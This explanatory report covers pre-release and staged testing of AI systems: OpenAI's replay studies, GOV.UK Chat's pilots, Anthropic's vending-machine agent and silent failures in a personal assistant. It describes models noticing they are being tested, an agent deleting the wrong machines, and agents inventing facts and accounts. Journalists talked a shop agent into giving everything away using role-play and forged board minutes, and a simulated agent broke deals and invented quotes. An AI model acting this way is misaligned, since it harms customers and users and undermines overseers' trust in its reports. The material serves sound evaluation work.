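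Williams and colleagues measured this with GPT-5.2. They had a separate copy of the model read GPT-5.2's live conversations, replays and answers to conventional tests, and judge whether each was real use or a test. The copy labeled 5.4% of the live conversations and 5.1% of the replays as tests, compared with between 98.9% and 100% of each group of conventional tests.

The copy's written reasoning showed that it relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py". Many of its mistakes about live traffic involved people who really were testing the model or wanted homework help. Some of the conventional tests were mathematics contests and coding exercises, which are easy to distinguish from ordinary chat. The comparison therefore supports the claim that replays look like live use more strongly than the claim that nobody could write a convincing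 test by hand.

A model that can recognize a test may not think about whether it is in one, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's own reasoning. The model explicitly mentioned being in a safety test in 0.018% of live conversations and 0.007% of replays, compared with 26.8% of the time in a group of 15 tests for scheming (secretly working against its developers or users). One large test accounts for most of that last figure, and in 13 of the 15 the rate was 4% or lower. A broader measure gave a more consistent result. GPT-5.2 reasoned about how someone might grade or monitor it in 62% of the scheming tests and 76% of the reward-hacking tests, but in only about 0.1% of live conversations and replays.

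### Why tools are hard to simulate

A replay is simple when the model only writes text. An agent that edits files or sends requests may make hundreds of tool calls in one session, and the result of each may depend on what earlier calls changed. By the time of the replay, the files have changed and the servers hold different data. Engineers can rarely rebuild everything as it was, and if they connect an untested model to the live systems, it might leak or delete data.

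OpenAI's solution is to have a second model simulate the tools. When the agent asks to read a file or run a command, the second model writes what the tool would probably have returned. It does this badly when it has to guess, so OpenAI gave it the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls with their results, and read-only access to live services.

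The original session is useful partly because it includes things that went wrong. If a service timed out, the simulator can reproduce the timeout, and Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead agents to misbehave.

OpenAI tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which its employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.5 redid the last part of each session with simulated tools. Another model then saw the real and simulated endings in random order and had to pick the real one. Without the four aids, it mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all four, it did so 49.5% of the time, about what chance would give.

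The researchers had tuned both the simulator and the judge over eight rounds, and a judge can find an ending realistic even if the agent would have acted differently with real tools. It is more useful to compare how often the agent misbehaves in simulation and in live use. When GPT-5.4 redid sessions from its own live use, its rates of misbehavior roughly matched the real ones, within the margin of error. The simulator is probably weakest when a new model takes a very different path from the old one, because the original session is then little help. Those are also the cases where one would expect new faults.

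Later results from internal use support the method. A replay before release indicated that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously objectionable actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when its own staff used the model. In one case, a user had authorized deleting three virtual machines. The model couldn't find them, so it picked three others, killed the processes running on them and deleted working files. Some of the replayed sessions came from staff who were already using an early version of Sol, so the replay was not purely a forecast.

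Simulated tools may also make a test easier to recognize. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being in a test in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. The comparison with the original sessions is inexact because they came from several models, but the rates were no longer close, as they had been for GPT-5.2's chats. Astra drew 34 flags for serious misbehavior and Sol drew 73. The difference was about as large when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model had shown awareness, so awareness expressed in the reasoning doesn't explain why Astra drew fewer flags, though a model could recognize a test without writing that down.

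### Replays without private logs

Only OpenAI has ChatGPT's recent conversations, so outsiders can't repeat the main study. Williams and colleagues tested whether they could instead use WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Its contributors got free access to older OpenAI models and agreed to let researchers publish their conversations.

GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each answered 100,000 WildChat conversations. The resulting forecasts of misbehavior were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent traffic. The WildChat forecasts were also right 64% of the time about which of two models would show less of a given kind of misbehavior, compared with 50% for guessing.

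An outside auditor would do somewhat worse than that. OpenAI's graders could read the model's private reasoning, which shows, for instance, whether a false statement contradicts that reasoning. Without it, the average error for deceptive behavior rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, although the difference could be due to chance. WildChat consists of conversations with ChatGPT, so it may work less well for other companies' models. Nobody has shown that public chats can substitute for data from agents that use tools.

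Even so, an estimate that is off by a factor of two or three is good enough if an auditor only wants to know whether a fault affects one reply in a hundred or one in ten thousand. A company with its own records should use those, because the furniture shop's old conversations resemble its future ones much more than a stranger's chats from 2023 do.

### What the study leaves out

The main study excluded business accounts, Codex, conversations with attached files, and users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. It also excluded all traffic through OpenAI's API, which other companies' software uses to reach those models. Most agents that companies build on OpenAI's models run through the API, so the forecasts apply to people chatting with ChatGPT. The furniture shop would have to run its own replay to learn anything about refunds.

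OpenAI says its experiments could not practically measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. OpenAI suggests replaying more of the conversations in which failures are likely, then adjusting the estimate to account for the oversampling, but it hasn't tested this. In the meantime, it recommends continuing to test the model with deliberate attacks.

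Old conversations also can't show how people will use abilities that the old model lacked. This mattered little for the four models in the study because they were similar, but the researchers warn that it may matter more after a large change in what a model can do. OpenAI faced such a change in 2026 with a model that can work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited use by the company's own staff exposed failures that the pre-release tests had missed, and that the company paused access.

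## GOV.UK Chat: from a dozen testers to public launch

The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the UK government's website, GOV.UK, built the first prototype of its chatbot in July 2023. Unlike OpenAI, GDS had no old conversations to replay, so it learned from invited testers, about a dozen at first and later thousands, and published findings along the way.

GOV.UK Chat answers questions about tax, benefits, driving and most other things the government publishes guidance on. GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains that the system searches GOV.UK for passages related to a question and gives them to a language model, which writes an answer based on them. This makes the model less likely to invent an answer outright. But the search can miss an important passage, or the model can leave one out of its answer.

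| Stage | Use | Model | What GDS measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| First outside testers, 2023 | about a dozen people | GPT-3.5 Turbo | experts' view of the answers |
| Invited pilot, late 2023 | 1,000 people invited | GPT-3.5 Turbo | experts' view of a sample of answers; 157 survey replies |
| Business pilot on the website, from November 2024 | 10,136 people, 23,838 questions | GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | 1,084 scored answers; 576 survey replies; 99 people doing timed tasks |
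| App pilot, 2025 | 641 people, 2,670 questions | Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,338 reviewed answers; 45 survey replies; reactions to answer speed |
| Quiet release in the app, March 26, 2026 | over 7,800 people and 15,000 questions by May 14 | a Claude model | live monitoring |
| Public announcement, May 14, 2026 | open to all users of the app | a Claude model | live monitoring |

### What each stage added

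The dozen testers took part in the fourth phase of the experiment, according to GDS's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024). Only government staff used the prototype in the first three phases. Some of them tried hard to make it misbehave (red teaming), and the developers added safeguards against the tricks that worked. Experts also checked answers against the guidance at every phase, so GDS must have known that some answers were wrong before anyone outside government used the prototype.

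The test with 1,000 invited users gave a clearer result, and the experts concluded that the answers weren't accurate enough for GOV.UK. In a few cases the chatbot had invented facts, mostly when the question was ambiguous or inappropriate. It also failed to answer some questions because the relevant page was too long for it to process. GDS could have found the long pages without any users, by measuring them. But some users dismissed the warnings about errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name, and GDS would have had more trouble discovering this alone, because the civil servants who built the chatbot knew too much about it to make that mistake.

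GDS then spent most of a year fixing the chatbot before testing it with a larger group. By November 2024, according to *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024), it had moved to newer models, added filters on which questions the chatbot should answer, and put links under each answer so that people could check it. Tax specialists at HMRC, the UK's tax authority, scored answers as the team worked on them. The long pause suggests that GDS did hold back wider testing because of the 2023 pilot's results, though it did not name a minimum accuracy score for moving between stages in its posts, whereas Utah named one for Legion.

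People could reach the business pilot from 30 pages about running a company, and GDS planned for up to 15,000 users, as ITPro's *UK government trials chatbots in bid to bolster small business support* reported. The pilot exposed another problem with ambiguous questions. When the chatbot couldn't confidently answer a question as phrased, some users got no answer at all, so GDS let it ask a clarifying question. The chatbot now answers 88% of questions within its scope, according to GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), which covers both the business and app pilots.

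For the app pilot, GDS switched to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. It had also changed how the system ranked search results and added a step that sorts incoming messages into categories such as greetings, requests for advice and answerable questions. Because the app pilot also had a new interface and covered a wider range of topics, nobody could tell from the pilots alone which change had helped, so GDS relied on pre-release tests. Its *govuk-chat-evaluation* software runs a set of questions through one part of the system and compares the output with what the team expected.

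GDS chose the users for the pilots, but after the March 26 release anyone with the app could open the chatbot. The number of users stayed low only because GDS didn't advertise it. GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that over the next seven weeks the chatbot performed as well as in the app pilot. It lists the topics people asked about most (tax, driving and transport, and benefits) but mentions no new kinds of failure. Either there were none, the monitoring didn't detect them, or GDS chose to leave them out.

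### How far to trust the rise from 76% to 90%

GDS reports that answer accuracy rose from 76% in its earliest benchmark to 90% across all topics. Assessors could rate an answer accurate only if it met "all the standards of published content". Many failed answers dealt correctly with part of the question but left out the rest.

That is a strict standard, and 90% would be a rather good result under it. But GDS's account of its engineering work lists accuracy and completeness as separate criteria. An answer is accurate if every fact in it matches GOV.UK, and complete if it includes every necessary detail. An answer that omits an income limit counts as a failure if the 90% follows the strict standard, but it could pass if assessors scored the two criteria separately and GDS reported only accuracy.

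Subject experts scored some answers, and automated tools, including language models, scored others. GDS doesn't report how many answers each scored or how often they agreed. It also gives no date, sample size or list of topics for the 76%. The chatbot almost certainly improved, given how much better the models became, but part of the 14-point rise could come from easier questions or a change in scoring. Sampling error is a smaller concern. If the 90% rests on the 1,338 answers reviewed in the app pilot, it is only about 1.6 points either way.

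If the chatbot answered 88% of the 15,000 questions it received between March 26 and May 14, and 10% of those answers were inaccurate or incomplete, then people received about 1,300 such answers in seven weeks.

An average also doesn't show which questions the chatbot got wrong. The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British research organization, tested general-purpose chatbots on questions about government services. They were mostly accurate, but all of them were inconsistent and gave some badly wrong answers. GOV.UK Chat draws on a narrower set of sources and may be steadier. Still, an average of 90% could mean 97% on driving licenses and 75% on tax, so people with tax questions would get wrong answers far more often.

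### What 26,000 questions can rule out

Before the launch, Ian Murray, then the minister for digital government, told The Times that the chatbot had been "tested to essentially destruction", according to Public Sector Network's *The model is not the service*. The two large pilots collected about 26,000 questions. If a particular failure appeared in none of 26,000 answers, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that its rate was no higher than about one in 8,700.

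That limit holds only if somebody checked every answer. GDS reports reviewing 1,084 answers in the business pilot and 1,338 in the app pilot, for a total of 2,422. If none of them contained the failure, the limit is about one in 800. Even that is optimistic, because the business pilot used a different model. The app pilot's 1,338 answers alone rule out only rates above about one in 450.

The limit is much weaker for any single topic, as it was for single drugs in Utah. If 1% of the answers reviewed in the app pilot (13 answers) were about help with childcare costs, and all of them were right, the error rate on that topic could still be as high as 21%.

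GDS could have run an automated grader over all 26,000 answers, which would tighten these limits for any fault the grader can detect. But an omitted exception is hard for a grader to detect too, especially if it is given only the passages the search found and the exception is on another page.

### Errors that outsiders found after the release

Around the time of the public announcement, the tax expert Dan Neidle told The Times that the chatbot gave misleading answers about tax. *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (Horton, 2026) lists childcare and capital gains tax among the subjects.

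Public Sector Network describes the childcare exchange, in which the chatbot was asked what would happen to someone's tax-free childcare, a government top-up for working parents, if their income rose by £1,000 from £99,000. It reportedly replied that the person would stay eligible because the scheme had no upper income limit that affected them at that level.

Taken literally, the conclusion may be right, because parents lose the benefit when their expected "adjusted net income" goes over £100,000, and this person would be at exactly £100,000. But adjusted net income isn't the same as salary, and a small bonus could take them over the limit. The answer left out the limit and included no question about other income, although GDS had added clarifying questions for ambiguous cases like this.

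The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which GDS belongs to, rejected the criticism. It told National Technology News (*UK government launches Claude-powered AI chatbot*) that the chatbot had responded appropriately to Neidle's questions. I find this hard to reconcile with GDS's own standard, because an answer about eligibility at £100,000 that doesn't mention the £100,000 limit is missing a necessary detail, whether or not its conclusion is right.

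The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which publishes tax guidance, ran its own test in May and described the results in *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). The chatbot gave some good answers, correctly explaining, for example, that £5,000 of bank interest doesn't by itself require a tax return. But when LITRG asked whether capital gains tax would be due on a house given to a sister, the chatbot incorrectly answered no. The tax system generally treats a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver may owe tax on money they never received.

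LITRG also asked whether someone with a pension of £33,000 had to repay their winter fuel payment, a benefit that better-off pensioners have to give back. The chatbot began by answering no. That is correct if the pension is the person's only income, but the £35,000 threshold applies to all taxable income. The answer later suggested checking the threshold, which helps only people who read that far. LITRG found lower accuracy on tax than GDS's 90%, though from a small set of questions.

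Which?, a British consumer organization, asked the chatbot how to reduce inheritance tax, and it refused to explain even after several rephrasings. The chatbot explained the basic rules on rental income well but didn't mention that landlords must choose between a £1,000 allowance and deducting their actual expenses.

These outsiders published their examples within about three months of the quiet release. GDS already knew that about one answer in ten fell short, usually because it was incomplete, so live use did not reveal the fault. LITRG and Which? typed in common questions, as any tester could have done before March 26. A pre-release test could take each income threshold on GOV.UK, ask about a person just below it, exactly on it and just above it, and check whether the answer mentions the threshold. GDS may have run tests like this without publishing them.

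GDS's engineers say they can't fix such errors question by question because the chatbot covers hundreds of thousands of pages. Instead, they look for changes that improve answers in general. That is sensible for a system of this size, but it means a known wrong answer can stay in service until a broader improvement happens to fix it.

### Why satisfied users are weak evidence of accuracy

In late 2023, nearly 70% of the people surveyed found the chatbot useful and just under 65% were satisfied with it, although GDS's experts had judged the prototype not accurate enough. Two years and several models later, the app pilot tested a version that scored 90% for accuracy. In that survey, 73% found it useful and 64% were satisfied, so users were about as happy with the prototype as with the later version.

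The surveys are too small to show whether users can tell the difference. Only 45 people answered the app pilot's survey, so 64% means 29 people. The true figure could be from about 50% to 78%, which is consistent with either a large improvement or a decline. The two groups of users also differed, and users may have liked the newer chatbot less because it was slow.

A better reason to doubt that users would notice the typical error is that an answer can look complete without the exception it should include. A parent who already knew about the £100,000 limit wouldn't need to ask, and other parents couldn't tell from the answer that the limit was missing. Experts notice because they compare the answer with the guidance. Users could follow the link and do the same, but the chatbot is supposed to save them from reading the guidance. The tax bill or the demand for repayment may also come a year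 after the survey. The same caution applies to the positive feedback that Meta received about its account-recovery assistant.

*How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) reports that some testers thought the answers couldn't be wrong because they came from GOV.UK. Others thought that only their own badly worded questions could cause errors, or that they would spot any mistake. GDS rewrote the introduction as a series of short messages that explained the risk. Just under 80% of research participants then understood that answers could be inaccurate, but about one in five still didn't. This was much better than before, although GDS had changed the wording of its question in the meantime.

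The app has less room for warnings. GDS's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) explains that designers condensed the three introductory messages into one for small screens. People also see three short screens on first use. GDS believes the message stayed clear but gives no new figure for how many people understand it. Meanwhile, the government's press release for the launch, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, promised business owners "instant, reliable answers".

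Users who trust a wrong answer also bear the cost. Which? points out that taxpayers remain responsible for their own returns, and that HMRC is unlikely to accept the chatbot's mistake as grounds for cancelling a penalty, because the app repeatedly displays reminders to check its answers.

### Attempts to manipulate the chatbot

Before the business pilot, GDS staff had jailbroken the chatbot in internal tests, manipulating it into producing harmful or inappropriate text (*GOV.UK Chat*, 2024). The pilots showed how often ordinary users would try to do the same. GDS counted 508 attempts, about one for every 52 questions, and reports that its safeguards stopped them all.

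If 508 attempts all failed, the rule of three puts the success rate below about 0.6% per attempt. But GDS could count only the attempts it recognized. The total would omit any attack that no filter caught and no reviewer read, and those are the attacks most likely to have succeeded. Most of the 508 may also have been idle experiments by curious people, since there is little to gain from making a government chatbot say something rude.

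The AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, tried to jailbreak the version used in the app pilot. According to *GOV.UK Chat*, GDS's official record of the system, the institute found it resilient overall but warned that nobody could guarantee that every attempt would fail. GDS probably learned more about jailbreaking from these deliberate attacks before release than from 26,000 mostly honest questions.

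### Slower answers for better ones

The chatbot takes 10.7 seconds on average to answer. GDS says the newest models are more capable but slower, and that it chose accuracy over speed. In the app pilot, GDS asked 144 people to try answers at four simulated speeds, and they were more satisfied with faster answers.

A team that widened its release based on satisfaction alone might therefore pick a faster model that makes more mistakes. Shorter answers could also be risky because they have less room for exceptions. When ODI researchers made general-purpose chatbots answer more briefly, their accuracy fell, though this may not apply to a system restricted to GOV.UK guidance.

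GDS is considering another way to reduce the wait, by showing users the beginning of an answer while the model writes the rest. Testers liked this, but GDS would first have to redesign its safeguards, because a filter currently checks each finished answer before the user sees it. People might also be more likely to stop reading at the opening "No" of an answer like the one about winter fuel payments.

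### How a chatbot that answers differs from an agent that acts

GOV.UK Chat makes no decisions and can't carry out transactions, such as changing a tax record or applying for a benefit, so a wrong answer does harm only if someone relies on it. The user is a last check, though not a very dependable one.

This limits the damage but makes it harder to detect. When the furniture shop's agent sends a refund to the wrong card, the payment appears in the shop's accounts, where somebody can eventually trace it. If a parent turns down a pay rise or fails to report one because of something they read in the app, GDS has a record of the answer but not of what the parent did next. HMRC might see the consequences without knowing that a chatbot was involved.

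GDS wants the chatbot to do more than answer questions. *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025) describes experiments with simple transactions, inspired by Ukraine's Diia.AI, and with passing people to staff in the right department. If the chatbot could apply for tax-free childcare on a parent's behalf, overlooking an income limit would lead to a false application instead of a misleading answer. None of the 26,000 pilot questions ended in a transaction, so GDS would need new pilots to learn how often such errors occur.

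## Anthropic's AI shopkeeper: a simulation compared with a real pilot

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let an AI agent run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers. Anthropic's partner in the experiment, Project Vend, was the startup Andon Labs, which had already built a simulation of almost the same job, so a pre-release test can be compared with a real pilot.

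### The simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) simulates a business that starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a vending machine. An AI agent finds products and wholesalers on the web, orders by email, keeps notes and sets prices. A second agent stands in for the person who stocks the machine, and another AI model writes the wholesalers' replies. A formula takes the place of customers and calculates each day's sales from the price, the weekday, the season, the weather and the variety on offer, so no customer can send the agent a message.

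The score is the business's final net worth, counting cash and unsold stock. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 over five runs, but its worst run ended at $476 with no sales. A person who tried the task once, for five hours, finished with $844.

Breakdowns usually began with a small misunderstanding about a delivery. The agent tried to stock the goods on the morning they were due, before they had arrived. A person would have tried again later. In Claude's worst run, the agent declared the business closed, and when the $2 daily fee continued, it wrote to the FBI to report a financial crime. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, wrongly accused a supplier of taking its money without delivering, and sent legal threats with a deadline of one second.

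### The shop in the office

The real shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, covers about a month in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop under the nickname Claudius. The agent could search the web, keep notes, change prices and email Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the shelves and, without the agent's knowledge, also acted as the wholesaler. Unlike the simulated agent, Claudius talked to its customers, who were Anthropic employees, on Slack.

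Employees began ordering cubes of tungsten, a very dense metal. The agent quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. The shop's value fell most steeply when the agent bought many cubes and offered them for less than it had paid.

The agent also gave discount codes to people who asked and gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. It offered Anthropic employees 25% off, although they were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, the agent announced a plan to end discount codes but offered them again within days. It passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that sells for $15 online. For a while, it told customers to send payments to a Venmo account that it had made up.

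On March 31, the agent described a conversation with an invented Andon Labs employee named Sarah. When a real employee corrected it, it threatened to find another restocking service and claimed to have signed its contract in person at the cartoon Simpsons' home address. The next morning it promised to deliver orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees pointed out that it couldn't wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It then invented a meeting at which security had explained the episode as an April Fool's joke, and went back to work. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode.

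| Failure in the shop | Whether it had appeared in the simulation |
|---|---|
| Selling below cost | Only in a milder form: one model set its prices too low to earn much |
| Discounts and free goods on request | No: customers couldn't ask for anything |
| Invented payment account | No: customers didn't need payment instructions |
| Claiming to be a person | No, but agents there also clung to false beliefs and sent alarmed emails |

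The simulation missed the discounts because Andon Labs designed it without customers who could ask for them. A model already played the suppliers, and having another play such customers would probably have exposed the fault quickly. The comparison is also a little unfair to the simulation, because the shop used a newer model than the published simulation runs did.

Employees noticed many of the faults quickly because they were the customers, but the agent often repeated a mistake after they pointed it out. Similar faults appeared at other companies. By late August 2025, Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with more than 500 users. *Safety Report August 2025* (Andon Labs, 2025) states that none of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from Andon Labs staff. During a "happy hour", one agent agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for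 $1 and to sell $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. It then asked Andon Labs for guidance and canceled the orders. People also copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each.

A human had to complete each purchase, so nobody got a MacBook for $5. Supervision in a pilot can hide faults, but here it mainly kept the losses small, because Andon Labs recorded what the agents had tried to do.

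### What phase two fixed

In December, a second Anthropic report also titled *Project Vend* (2025) described a more successful business. The shop had moved to Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5, and had expanded to four machines, two in San Francisco and one each in New York and London. Loss-making weeks had largely disappeared.

Some of the changes directly addressed the earlier losses. The agent could now always see what it had paid for each item, which made it harder to sell below cost by accident, and it could collect payment before ordering. Anthropic also instructed it to research the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. The company considers this one of the most helpful changes. It tended to raise prices and lengthen waits, but the quotes were more realistic.

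A supervising agent was much less useful. Anthropic added a "CEO" called Seymour Cash to set sales targets and approve financial decisions. Discounts then fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Seymour approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. It ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses. The two agents sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic suspects the business made money in spite of Seymour. A separate agent that designed custom merchandise worked better, which the company attributes partly to a clear division of tasks.

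Anthropic kept changing the models, tools and instructions, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the improvement. Anthropic also acknowledges that customers had begun to tire of pressing for deals, which may explain some of it.

Employees could still talk the agents into bad decisions. Both agents were ready to agree months ahead on a price for a large onion purchase, until someone told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts. Claudius tried to hire an employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. During a vote on the supervising agent's name, an employee claimed without evidence that a whole department had backed a colleague's suggestion. Claudius believed this and eventually announced that the colleague was now the actual chief executive, and Anthropic had to intervene.

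### Journalists as the new customers

Anthropic's employees were playing fewer tricks on the AI shopkeeper by then, so the company looked for people who were new to it. In mid-November 2025, it offered the shop to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (Stern, 2025) describes the three weeks that followed.

The newsroom started with the phase-one version of the agent. Only a handful of people could message it, and it followed its rules strictly. The Journal then let in nearly 70 journalists. One of them persuaded the agent, over more than 140 messages, that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a day of free goods. Another cited a fake company rule and told it to stop charging, and it cut every price to zero. The agent also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, then gave them all away. By then, it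 was more than $1,000 in the red.

After a week, the newsroom got the phase-two version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash. For a while, it rejected price cuts and special orders. Then the journalist behind the Soviet story produced a document stating that the business had a duty to provide fun, and forged minutes in which its board suspended Seymour's authority and all for-profit sales. Claudius passed both on to Seymour, who eventually accepted them, and everything was free again.

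The staff pilot had shown what kind of failure to expect. Anthropic's employees had already obtained free goods by asking, and an agent that accepted an invented vote about its chief executive might well accept forged board minutes. But the profit figures from phase two gave no sign that the same setup could give away everything within two weeks of starting to serve new customers.

The first few journalists were an even worse guide to what would happen with more users. The shop had one price list, so one persuasive customer could change the prices for everybody. If each user independently had a 3% chance of finding an argument that made everything free, the chance of at least one success would be 14% with five users and 88% with 70. The real journalists weren't independent, because they could copy each other's tricks. A canary release limits the damage when each failure affects one customer,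 but it gives much less protection when all customers share the same prices.

Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may have lost track of its goals as messages filled its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. If so, a short trial with a few quiet users would miss the fault for a second reason, because too little text would build up. Anthropic also told Stern that the model had fewer guardrails than the models its ordinary users get.

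### Whether failures provoked for fun count

The employees and journalists knew they were taking part in an experiment and had colleagues to entertain, so they did things most customers wouldn't, such as spending hours convincing the machine that it was in a Moscow basement. Andon Labs typically saw several attempts a day at each site to fool its agents, and it concedes that this may make the results less realistic. A retailer therefore can't use the newsroom's losses to estimate what it would lose per customer.

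But the agent also failed without being tricked. It passed up an offer of $100 for a $15 six-pack, and it invented a payment account, though Anthropic doesn't report that anyone tricked it into doing so. In the newsroom, Stern found a colleague searching the side of the machine for cash that Claudius had falsely claimed to have left there.

Members of the public would also have better reasons to try such tricks, because they could sell a free PlayStation, whereas an employee who gets a free tungsten cube does it for fun. Customers have also talked ordinary company chatbots into making promises. I think playful employees are good at finding what can go wrong, but they give a company a poor idea of how often it will. They also find fewer problems once they get bored, which a company may mistake for an improvement in the agent.

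### Later shops and simulations

Before a conference in June 2026, Andon Labs had another agent, Vendo, buy supplies for attendees, and about 25 journalists at Fortune tried to break it. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Vendo refused requests for firearms and marijuana. It also rejected a forged letter on hotel letterhead, a trick similar to the one that had worked on Seymour Cash. But it couldn't handle dozens of requests at once. It lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they weren't, and then ordered everything the night before the conference. The supplies arrived just in time. A trial with one customer at a time would not have exposed these failures.

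Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune that after six months the machine in Anthropic's office was doing so well that it had become "a bit boring". That would have been around the end of 2025, about when the journalists were emptying their own machine.

Andon Labs has since moved on to harder businesses, including a café in Stockholm. In *Vending-Bench*, a talk on the company's tests, Petersson (2026) describes how the café's agent, running on Google's Gemini, agreed to give a customer a 99% discount. The company replaced Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was much harder to manipulate. But when staff asked the new agent to justify the café's opening hours, it cited the lack of sales outside those hours, when the café was closed.

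The simulations have become harder too. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a version that lasts a simulated year, includes adversarial suppliers and draws on lessons from real deployments. In another version, Arena, several agents run competing machines. Claude Opus 5 finished one contest with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model also invented competitors' quotes when bargaining with suppliers, broke 11 truces with rival agents and paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across six runs.

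This is the opposite of Claudius's generosity, and a company that looked only at the balance would miss it. *AutoVend* (2026), a paper on another simulated vending business, similarly cautions that final results reveal little about why an agent succeeds or fails. It is unclear whether Opus 5 would treat real customers this way. Petersson reports that another Claude model, Fable, considered withholding a refund in a simulation because the customer wasn't real and so couldn't be hurt.

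Andon Labs is now trying to combine simulation with real use by copying a real business at a chosen moment, including the agent's history, and simulating what happens next. According to Petersson, this makes models much less likely to recognize the simulation, especially in the first few turns. The company used the method on an incident at an AI-run radio station, where a listener had requested a song closely associated with Nazi marches and Gemini had played it. In 25 trials per model, Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never did. A model that refuses in all 25 trials could still play the song up to about 11% of the time, but Andon Labs can easily run more trials. It could use the same method to check whether a new shopkeeper still accepts forged board minutes before journalists use it.

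## Silent failures and shadow mode in one working agent system

The Wall Street Journal's staff could see their vending machine giving everything away, but other failures are harder to notice because the agent's output looks normal and no alarm goes off. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 of these silent failures in one working system. Wu, an independent researcher, then built an automatic observer to detect some of them and initially ran it in shadow mode.

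The system is a personal assistant that Wu has run since March 2026. It answers messages on WhatsApp and Discord, and about 40 scheduled jobs collect material, summarize it and send digests to the user. Wu couldn't start with a canary release, which tries a change on a few users first, because a personal assistant has no wider group of users. The 22 incidents date from April 9 to June 2. In each one, the failure reached live use and continued for a time while every automatic indicator looked healthy.

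| Kind of failure | Incidents | Time unnoticed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between computers | 1 | hours to weeks | The live Mac lacked a command that the development machine had, so every tool appeared unavailable |
| Wrong assumptions | 4 | days | A program looked for a file in three wrong places, then ran without its filter for five days |
| Lost error messages | 5 | hours to days | An alert gave only "502: Bad Gateway", though the original error showed that a free quota had run out |
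| Invented content | 4 | hours to days | A digest announced a software release that never happened |
| Skipped steps and misleading diagnostics | 8 | up to 60 days | macOS blocked the backups, and also blocked the diagnostic tools, whose empty results looked normal |

Wu reports silent failures lasting from 13 hours to 60 days. In the 13-hour case, the agent saved notes in a file called HEARTBEAT.md, with no sign that the name was special. The file contained an instruction to answer with a fixed code word if nothing needed attention, and another part of the system deleted that code word from outgoing messages. The user got no replies, although every component was working as designed. Faults like this, in the connections between simple parts, lasted longest.

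### How an error became a news story

Wu uses the term **fail-plausible** for a failure in which the system turns an internal error into a fluent, believable and false report. The clearest example began with one malformed character:

1. The character, in text copied from the web, crashed a program while it was writing a request to a language model.
2. The model service received half a request and returned "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
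3. A logging function printed this error where the next program expected results, so that program stored it as a finding.
4. A second model, asked to look for patterns in the findings, wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". (Hugging Face is a site where developers share AI models.)
5. The system sent this to the user as a routine digest.

A person reading the output caught the fabrication. Wu made several repairs, the most important of which was a small change that sent error messages to a separate channel. Malformed characters are common in web text, so a simple pre-release test could have found this fault by feeding one in and checking whether an error message appeared among the stored findings.

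In another case, the system saved a monitoring alert in the chat history as an ordinary message. Thirty-six minutes later, the user asked an unrelated question about software design, and the model replied with instructions to give a scheduling program access to the whole disk.

### Who noticed, and what the tests had covered

People reading the output noticed roughly 70% of the silent failures, for example when a digest seemed shallow or the previous day's hadn't arrived. The system's 4,286 unit tests, which check small pieces of code, and 827 other checks kept passing during most of the incidents.

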